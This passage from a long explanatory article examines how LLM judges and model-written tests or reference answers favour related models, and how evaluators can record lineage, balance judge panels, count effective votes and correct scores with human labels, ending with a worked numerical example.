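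Xu and colleagues also had the models write open-ended prompts like those on Chatbot Arena, answer them and grade the answers themselves. For prompts in Bemba, the gains were 0.39 for Gemini, 0.22 for GPT and 0.18 for Claude. For English and Korean, the gains were near zero for Gemini and Claude but about 0.21 for GPT, although the researchers describe self-bias in both languages as near zero. Part of GPT's gain probably comes from ties, because its benchmark also gave the other two models better ranks than the other benchmarks did, by an average of 0.11 in English and 0.06 in Korean. The rest of the gain is small, but three models are too few to say how a fourth would behave.

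The same study offers a small test of whether a model's benchmark favours a related model. All three benchmarks ranked the open-weight models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B in that order on Bemba. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, but Gemma's average rank on Gemini's benchmark was 1.13, between 1.11 on GPT's and 1.16 on Claude's. These results show no sign that Gemini's benchmark favoured Gemma, although Gemma led so clearly that it had little room to do better.

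### Tests with a model's answer key

A model-written test can be biased even if no judge is involved. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write questions with an answer key, then marked every model's answers against the key. To measure self-bias, they divided each model's accuracy on its own test by a comparison group's average accuracy on that test, then subtracted the same ratio for a test made by people. A model that is 10% more accurate than the group on its own test and exactly average on the human one has a self-bias of 0.10. Self-bias averaged 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding.

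To find the cause, they changed one part of the test at a time.

| Possible cause | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the key | Human questions, with the model's own key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, with o3-mini rewording them and supplying the key | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | Human questions and key, with the model rewording the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

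The three effects overlap, so they add up to more than the total. Errors in the key account for 67% of their sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model gains a point when it repeats a mistake it made in the key, while a rival that answers correctly loses one. Related models tend to share errors, so a model related to the one that wrote the key should also benefit, but these averages cover only models that took their own tests. Wording has the smallest effect, so a stylistic fingerprint would be a poor guide to the bias in this kind of test.

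In Silencer, Yuan and colleagues' remedy, several models contribute topics, reword one another's questions, and correct their answer keys after seeing the others' answers. In mathematics, these steps lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the models' questions into one test lowered it to 0.022, and giving some models' questions more weight brought it to 0.014. Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full method reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01, while using roughly 30% more tokens. The correlation between models' results on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

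Pooling works mainly by dilution. If three models each write a third of the test, each model's advantage applies to only a third of the questions, which would reduce an advantage of 0.100 to 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three models. Dilution would help much less if models from T's family wrote most of the questions, because student S could then keep most of its advantage. The weighting could make this worse, because it favours models whose tests give results similar to the pool's, and a large family could dominate the pool.

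### References and word overlap

Free-text reference answers add another problem, because a correct answer can lose marks for its wording. This is easiest to see with automatic metrics that count shared words. Suppose the question is when and why a bridge closed, and teacher T wrote the reference "It was closed in 2019 due to flood damage." Its nine words form eight pairs of neighbouring words. The table shows how many of those pairs appear in each of three invented answers of the same length.

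| Answer | Correct? | Shared pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was shut in 2019 due to flood damage. | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Flood damage forced the bridge to close in 2019. | Yes | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| It was closed in 2016 due to flood damage. | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |

The first two answers are equally correct, but the first scores three times as high because its sentences are structured like T's. The third also has T's sentence structure, and it gets the same score as the first despite giving the wrong year. A student that learned T's phrasing would often outscore an equally correct model that hadn't.

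Translation researchers knew of this risk before chatbots were widely used. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) raises the concern that when references are written in the stiff style typical of translations, overlap metrics reward machine output in the same style. For the study, people paraphrased the references to reduce this effect.

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda et al., 2026) provides a more direct measurement. Translation services often have people correct a machine's output instead of translating from scratch, and these corrected versions serve as references. The paper compares 24,220 corrected Hindi translations with the older machine output that the editors had started from, and with new translations by GPT-OSS-120B. The corrected version was closer to the older output in 55.3% of cases and to GPT-OSS's in 23.7%, with the rest tied. If anything, this understates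 the usual resemblance to the older output, because the sample includes only translations whose style the editors had modernised.

They then trained GPT-OSS-120B in several ways and compared the results on 5,000 new passages. BLEU scores translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the reference in sequences of one to four words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the quality of each translation on seven points, including accuracy, fluency and adherence to the company's style guide.

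| Version of GPT-OSS-120B | BLEU | Change in share passing all seven checks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.4 | – |
| Trained to imitate corrected translations | 45.8 | +1.8 |
| Trained with StalePO, which learns from the corrections without imitating them | 36.4 | +14.9 |

The imitator gained 8.4 points of BLEU with little improvement in quality, while StalePO, the version with the best quality, had a lower BLEU score than the original. Professional translators who checked 2,000 passages confirmed that StalePO improved on the original by 13.8 points. Some of its lower BLEU may reflect lower accuracy, since the translators also found that the share of passages passing the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points. But some of it came from choices that the style guide required, such as spelling the English word "enter" in Hindi script where the references used a formal Hindi word.

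The imitator most closely resembles a student model scored against a related model's reference answer, because it learned from text based on the older systems' output. It also learned the human editors' habits, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 8.4 points came from the older systems and how much from the editors.

### References given to a judge

A judge can recognise a paraphrase, so it should be less sensitive to wording than BLEU. The reference can still influence which points the judge gives credit for. If T's reference gives three causes of a war, S may well give the same three, and a rival that replaces one of them with an equally important fourth could lose marks for the omission.

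References have a large effect on judges. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judges a reference labelled as worth full marks, and 35% to 49% of their scores changed on a five-point scale. Agreement with human scores generally improved. When the reference carried a lower mark, several judges tended to give the candidate a similar mark. The study didn't vary who had written the reference, so it doesn't show whether a reference written by one model raises the scores of related models.

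Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *RAGalyst*, found that judges can treat extra detail as a fault. They tested systems that look up documents before answering, using 1,500 questions and reference answers that a model wrote from short extracts. GPT-5 diagnosed why answers lost marks, and classed 71% of all the answers as more specific than the reference. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the references and the answers, but it saw more source material when answering and so wrote more. A model's answers therefore may not closely match its own references if the instructions or sources differ.

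In 2024, reference answers seemed likely to solve the problem of self-preference. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions from each of three datasets and judge one another's answers as true or false. They found no significant self-preference and credited the references, but they didn't repeat the test without references to check that explanation. The 2026 study of Taiwanese examination questions also found no favouritism among judges that mostly had official answers.

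In both studies, the references came from sources other than the models being compared. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that a model can gain an advantage from its own answer key even when the marking is mechanical. A reference can limit a judge's bias, but it also gives the reference's author more influence over the score.

### Testing kinship between reference and candidate

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of testing a model against reference answers written by a related model. Two studies come fairly close. In one, Gao and colleagues had three models each write questions and reference answers, then tested all three on each set. They report little evidence that a model did better on its own set. But because each model wrote both, the study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the reference answers. The answers were also short facts drawn from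 a document, which left little room for a model's habits to show.

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared questions and references by GPT-4o with human ones on four document collections. The two kinds of test mostly agreed on which search settings were best when the answering model stayed the same. They often disagreed on which of five answering models was best, and on some measures the rankings were partly reversed. The researchers suspect a bias towards GPT-4o's style, among other causes.

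The reference answers can't fully explain why the rankings disagreed, because they also disagreed on measures that don't use references. GPT-4o's questions were also simpler and more specific than the human ones. In two of the four collections, experts had made the "human" references by editing a deployed assistant's answers, so a model had influenced those references too. The agreement on search settings is easier to explain, because when the same model writes every answer, any advantage from kinship is about equal for all the systems and largely cancels out.

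A proper test would start from questions written by people. Teacher T and an unrelated teacher U would each write a reference for every question, and experts would check that both were correct and equally complete. Two students with the same base model, S trained by T and V trained by U, would answer the questions, and a judge from a third family would score every answer against each reference separately. Suppose the average scores were:

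| Student | Scored against T's references | Scored against U's references |
|---|---|---|
| S, trained by T | 80 | 74 |
| V, trained by U | 75 | 77 |

S scores 6 points higher with T's references, and V scores 2 points lower with them. These results are consistent with T's references raising every student's score by 2 points, and each student gaining 4 points when its own teacher wrote the reference. The first effect alone would raise both students' scores equally. As in the crossed comparison of judges, differences in the students' ability cancel out.

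Researchers could extend the design to find the cause of the bonus. Having an editor rewrite T's references in U's style would show whether the bonus depends on wording or on the choice of points. Leaving some of T's mistakes uncorrected would show how much students gain from sharing them. Scoring the same answers with BLEU would show how much of the bonus a judge avoids by recognising paraphrases. T and U could also write the questions, with each set of questions paired with each set of references, to separate the effect of who wrote the questions from the effect of who wrote the references.

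## Designing an evaluation that kinship cannot decide

Evaluators cannot guarantee that a candidate is unrelated to every model that wrote or graded its test. A more realistic aim is a ranking that would stay the same if any one of those models turned out to be related to the candidate. Most of the work comes before scoring, because correcting the scores afterwards requires judges and human labels that the evaluator must already have.

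### Record lineage first

The evaluator starts with a table listing the developer, base model, release date and teacher models of every candidate, judge, question writer and reference writer. Each entry also needs a status, such as documented, suspected or unknown. This takes a few hours for a handful of models. The bar for "suspected" can be low, because the evaluator can replace a judge without accusing anyone.

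The table should also include teachers of teachers. In Li and colleagues' experiments, students two steps removed from GPT-4o or Gemini showed about as much leakage as direct students. The evaluator should fix the rules for excluding judges before seeing any scores, because someone who looks for related models only after learning who won can nearly always find a reason to drop an inconvenient judge.

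### Leave judges less to decide

A judge's kinship can't affect a verdict that comes from running a program. But an objective criterion doesn't give the same protection if a judge still has to apply it. In Pombal and colleagues' coding tests, GPT-5 had to predict the results instead of running the code, and it wrongly passed 38% of its own failures. Software should give the verdict wherever it can run the code or compare a number with an answer key. Advice, explanations and stories can't be checked this way.

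People can mark those, but human marking is expensive. Yang and colleagues scored 2,000 answers with two judge models for $77.81 and estimate that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. That is about 4 cents an answer for the models and $2.50 to $3.75 for people, so most evaluators can afford human marks only for a sample.

Changing the judging format can reduce self-preference a little. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference with yes-or-no criteria than with pairwise comparison. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of overall, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average and required only a new prompt. However, five general headings made almost no difference in Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings, so this remedy may not carry over to other tasks.

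Pombal and colleagues also found more self-preference on criteria that describe a fault, such as excessive length, than on criteria that describe a merit. Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed lowered self-preference too, but this is riskier because judges may disagree most about the difficult points that separate good answers from excellent ones.

Questions and reference answers should come from people or from several unrelated models, with no model family contributing more than its share. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics test, pooling the questions removed most of the advantage models had on questions they wrote themselves, while using a modest number of extra tokens. Evaluators who record who wrote each question can compare a candidate's scores across writers without further testing. They should examine a candidate more closely if it does unusually well on only one writer's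 questions.

### Exclude related judges or balance the families

The choice of judges can change many results. Awuni and colleagues compared several panels with a balanced panel that had a judge from each of the study's four model families. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate gave a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. Favouritism doesn't explain all of these changes, because panels also differ in how accurate and consistent their judges are. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

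If the evaluator excludes a judge because it is related to a candidate, the judge should be removed from every candidate's score, not just its relative's. Otherwise the candidates would face different panels, and an unusually strict judge would lower the scores of everyone except its relative. When every candidate has a relative on the panel, this rule might leave no judges. In pairwise comparison, the evaluator can instead use only the judges unrelated to both candidates in each pair, though each pair then receives fewer verdicts.

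Balancing keeps all the judges and ensures that each candidate has one from its own family, so that the bonuses roughly cancel. They cancel completely only if the judges are equally biased. Suppose one judge adds 8 points to its relative's score and another adds 3. In a panel of four, the average score rises by 2 points for one candidate and 0.75 for the other, leaving an unearned gap of 1.25 points. Awuni and colleagues reported lifts of 3.4 to 8.4 points, so a gap of this size is realistic. Balancing also fails when a relation is hidden. Student S may come from a developer with no judge on the panel but still be related to one of the judges through its teacher.

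Panels of judges reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. On code, the panel wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.18 times as often as unrelated models' failures, compared with 20.15 times when GPT-5 judged alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the five changes on that benchmark was statistically clear.

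GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so whenever the panel passed one of its failures, at least two other judges must have voted to pass it. The remaining ratio of 4.18 therefore suggests that GPT-5's mistakes are hard for any judge to spot, which no choice of judge families would fix.

Pombal and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to including accurate judges and less to mixing families. Their regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the average of the judges' individual ratios, not the panel's ratio, and shows higher self-preference among more accurate judges.

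### Count the independent votes

A large panel looks reassuring, but judges that make the same mistakes add little to one another. If $n$ judges' errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

With independent judges, $r$ is 0 and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the actual variance gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

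$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven families. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44. The nine judges therefore counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

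The panel's majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. On three tests of reasoning about short texts, the panel was equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. It was clearly less accurate than the best judge on two of the tests and about as accurate on the third. On that third test, the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items on which all nine judges agreed. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

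Some of this correlation comes from ambiguous items, because the reasoning tests took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer. But even on items where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67 votes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same with rubrics. A panel of three judges never beat the most accurate judge in the comparison, and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. Across 92 errors that a judge called Jev Noul made on HealthBench, the other three judges made the same error in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

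Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve this. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the count from 2.18 votes to 1.93. Family mattered more on RewardBench, where the correlation was 0.11 higher within families than between them.

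The effective number of votes measures shared errors, though, and doesn't measure favouritism towards a particular candidate. If one of nine judges adds 9 points to its relative's score, the panel's average rises by one point, however correlated the judges' errors are. So a panel can dilute one judge's bias and still be little more accurate than a single judge. Kohli's first five judges provided about 90% of the independence of all nine, so beyond five an evaluator would do better to spend the money on human labels, which are also needed to identify the best judge.

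### When the best judge is a relative

A wholly unrelated judge may not exist. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably somewhat related through distillation or similar training data. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose errors resemble their own, even when those models come from other developers. The evaluator therefore has to choose the judges with the weakest plausible connections to the models being evaluated and check the judges' errors against human verdicts.

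Excluding a relative can also do more harm than good if it is much the most accurate judge. Suppose a judge passes a share $q_1$ of acceptable answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of unacceptable ones. If a share $\theta$ of a candidate's answers is really acceptable, the share that the judge passes is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)=(1-q_0)+\theta D,\qquad D=q_0+q_1-1$$

$D$, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. If the judge has the same error rates for two candidates, the gap between their scores is $D$ times the true gap.

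Suppose a rival is truly 6 points better than S. Judge J has a $D$ of 0.85, so it would show a gap of 5.1 points, but its 2-point bonus for S reduces that to 3.1. An unrelated judge with a $D$ of 0.5 shows a gap of 3.0, so replacing J gains nothing. If the bonus were 4 points, J would show a gap of only 1.1, and the unrelated judge would be better. The unrelated judge is also better when the two candidates are nearly tied, because J's bonus then decides which one ranks higher.

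When judging code, Llama 4 Maverick, which isn't related to GPT-5, passed 58% of the incorrect programs written by unrelated models. Even if it had passed every correct program, its $D$ would be only 0.42, and a 10-point gap between two candidates would look like about 4 points. GPT-5's self-preference added only about 2 points to its own score, so its verdicts would distort a 10-point gap less than Maverick's, even in a comparison involving its own code.

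However, Yang and colleagues found that several of their most capable judges were also among the most biased, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a strong judge's bonus is small. If human labels are available, the evaluator can measure the bonus and decide on that basis.

### Show every pair in both orders

In pairwise comparison, each judge should see every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. This doubles the number of judge calls. Awuni and colleagues found that the winner changed in 55.4% of verdicts when the order changed, so showing each pair only once would have been close to useless for some judges.

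Gemma's verdicts in the two orders disagreed 78.8% of the time, which is too often for ordinary uncertainty to explain. If a judge picks its favourite answer with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$, they disagree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. That is about 79% when $q$ is 0.88, so Gemma was probably choosing the first answer most of the time.

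Counting a reversed pair as a tie cancels the effect of position, but it also discards any favouritism on that pair. On the pairs where both verdicts agreed, the average family lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. The difference shows that ties can hide a lot of favouritism, although the larger figure isn't a better estimate, since it leaves out most of the least consistent judges' verdicts. Evaluators should report each judge's reversal rate and consider replacing any judge that reverses more than half the time. Scoring answers one at a time avoids the problem.

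### Keep a human-labelled sample

Every correction for favouritism needs some independent evidence of which answers are good. Li and colleagues tested other remedies in the same experiment where paraphrasing failed to reduce GPT-4's bias towards students of GPT models. They used human votes to decide whether the student or its rival should have won each comparison. They then calculated the error bias by taking the percentage of the rival's wins that GPT-4 gave to the student and subtracting the percentage of the student's wins that it gave to the rival. For example, if these are 35% and 17%, the error bias is 18 points.

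| Remedy | Error bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One general adjustment from held-out comparisons | 20.7 |
| Separate adjustments from similar held-out comparisons | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy, contextual calibration, made a large difference. It estimates how much GPT-4 favours the student on similar held-out comparisons, then shifts the new verdict by that amount. The general adjustment shifts every verdict by the same amount, and it made the bias slightly worse, perhaps because the bias varies between kinds of question.

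Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and 7.3 points is still a substantial bias. The evaluator should also check the judge's overall agreement with people, because a low error bias doesn't show that a judge is accurate. A judge that flipped a coin would have an error bias of zero.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends solving the equation for $p$ to recover the true share of acceptable answers:

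$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat D}$$

The hats denote estimates. The evaluator estimates $q_0$ and $D$ from answers that people have marked. Reusing estimates from one model's answers for every candidate is unsafe, because a judge may be more lenient towards a related model's mistakes than towards those of other models.

Suppose the judge passes 69% of S's answers. On a rival's answers, people found that it passes 90% of the good ones and rejects 80% of the bad ones. Using those rates for S gives an estimate that 0.49/0.70, or 70%, of its answers are good. But if the judge still passes 90% of S's good answers and rejects only 65% of its bad ones, the correct estimate is 0.34/0.55, or 62%. Using the rival's rates would then overstate the share of S's answers that are good by 8 percentage points.

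Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a correction with shared rates can increase a judge's error. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($D$ = 0.09) but did better on Qwen's ($D$ = 0.38).

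A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same mistake even though it is related to Gemma 3. So a judge's errors can vary between candidates for reasons unrelated to favouritism. Fiedler got the right order with a different method that used separate labels for each candidate, though it overstated Gemma's lead, putting it at 14 or 15 points.

### Use the labels efficiently

That method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judges only to add precision, so it needs human labels for every candidate. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

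*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to public voting sites, which choose the next pair of models to show partly based on earlier votes. It weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair, so that pairs shown often don't have too much influence. It also learns a separate weight for the judge's predictions on each pair of models. If the judge predicts human votes poorly on a pair, that weight shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human votes.

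In large samples, the result is never less precise than one from human votes alone. In simulations, the method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53%. It still needs human votes, because unless the judge is perfect, the site has to keep showing every pair some of the time.

Sometimes a new model has no human votes at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, estimate its place from judges' verdicts alone, after learning from older models how each judge differs from people. They model the log-odds that judge $m$ prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ as

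$$c_m(\theta_i-\theta_j)+h_m(x_i,x_j)$$

where $\theta_i-\theta_j$ is the difference between the two models' scores with human voters, $c_m$ is the judge's sensitivity to that difference, and $h_m$ is its bias towards observable features $x$ such as length and formatting. On Chatbot Arena data, this gave smaller errors than the methods they compared it with.

The method isn't a safe remedy for preference leakage, however, because Zhou and colleagues assume that the features capture all of the judge's bias. If J favours S for an inherited habit that the features miss, the method will count that favour as quality. More judge verdicts won't fix this or remove the uncertainty in the human scores of the older models.

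### Publish how the result depends on the judges

Recalculating the ranking without a given judge takes almost no extra work, because the verdicts already exist. The evaluator should publish the rankings computed with all the judges, without the suspected relatives, and without each family in turn. If two candidates change places between these rankings, their order is unsettled, and choosing the ranking that looks most plausible would reintroduce the evaluator's own preferences.

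This check matters most when leads are small. Awuni and colleagues report a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbours in AlpacaEval 2.0's top ten, based on a snapshot from May 2026. They also report an average family lift of 6.7 points, though on a somewhat different scale.

Fiedler recommends stating whether the scores are raw or corrected, which candidates' answers people labelled, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. Reports should also give each judge's $q_0$, $q_1$ and $D$ for each candidate. A large difference in $D$ between two candidates is a warning that one correction won't suit both, but a small difference doesn't prove the correction safe. In mathematics, the correction misjudged a near-tie even though the judges' $D$ was similar for both models.

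### A worked example

Suppose four candidates, S, A, B and C, each answer 1,000 open-ended questions, and judges J, K, L and M decide whether each answer is acceptable. The lineage table lists only one relation, which is that S's suspected teacher is T, a model from J's family. The results table gives the percentage of each candidate's answers that each judge passes.

| Candidate | J | K | L | M | Average of all four | Average without J |
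|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 76 | 69 | 71 | 67 | 70.75 | 69 |
| A | 69 | 70 | 72 | 68 | 69.75 | 70 |
| B | 65 | 66 | 68 | 64 | 65.75 | 66 |
| C | 60 | 61 | 63 | 59 | 60.75 | 61 |

The raw ranking is S, A, B, C. J's pass rate for S is 7 points higher than the other judges' average, but its pass rate for the other models is 1 point lower. Without J, the ranking is A, S, B, C.

The evaluator also has people mark each candidate's answers to 200 further questions, chosen at random from the same source. At Yang and colleagues' estimated prices, these 800 marks cost $2,000 to $3,000. K, L and M mark the same answers. The adjusted score for each candidate is

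$$\hat\theta=H+\lambda\,(F_{1000}-F_{200})$$

where $H$ is the percentage that people passed, and $F_{1000}$ and $F_{200}$ are the average percentages that K, L and M passed on the two sets of questions. The last term corrects for the human sample being slightly easier or harder than the main test. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the judges predict the human marks.

| Candidate | People, 200 questions | K, L and M, same 200 | K, L and M, main 1,000 | Adjusted score |
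|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0 | 72 | 70 | 68.5 |
| B | 68.5 | 68 | 66 | 67.0 |
| S | 64.5 | 71 | 69 | 63.0 |
| C | 60.0 | 63 | 61 | 58.5 |

To choose $\lambda$, count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose the human marks have a variance of 0.22, the judges' average mark for an answer has a variance of 0.14, and the covariance between them is 0.126, for every candidate. The weight that gives the most precise result is

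$$\lambda=\frac{0.126}{0.14\,(1+200/1000)}=0.75$$

The judges passed 2 points more on the human sample than on the main test, so every candidate's adjusted score is 1.5 points below its human score. The variance of an adjusted score is

$$\frac{0.22+0.75^2(0.14)-2(0.75)(0.126)}{200}+\frac{0.75^2(0.14)}{1000}=0.00063$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.025 or 2.5 points, so each score has a 95% margin of about 4.9 points. Human marks alone would have a margin of 6.5 points, and would need about 350 marks per candidate, instead of 200, to match the margin of the adjusted scores.

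The adjusted ranking is A, B, S, C, but much of it is uncertain. Because the candidates answer the same questions, some of their errors cancel when the evaluator compares them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error for the difference between two candidates is 5.8 points. A leads S by 5.5 points (interval −0.3 to 11.3) and S leads C by 4.5 (−1.3 to 10.3), so S could rank anywhere from first to fourth. Only the leads of A and B over C are clear, and they remain clear after correcting for the six comparisons.

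Comparison with the human marks also suggests that K, L and M, the three judges that seemed unrelated, may have favored S. Their pass rate for S's answers was 6.5 points higher than people's, while for the other candidates it was 1.5 points higher on average. The 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.3 points, so it could be chance. The judges might also have some distant connection to T or all favor S's style, or the people might have undervalued S's answers. Excluding J could not have revealed this difference, because an error shared by all the remaining judges can be detected only by comparing them with human marks.

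The evaluator could reasonably publish that A and B did better than C, that S's first place depended on a judge with a suspected relation to S's teacher, and that S's true position is unsettled. If the order of S and A matters, about 530 human-marked answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5.5 points. That would mean marking 330 more answers from each, at a cost of roughly $1,700 to $2,500.
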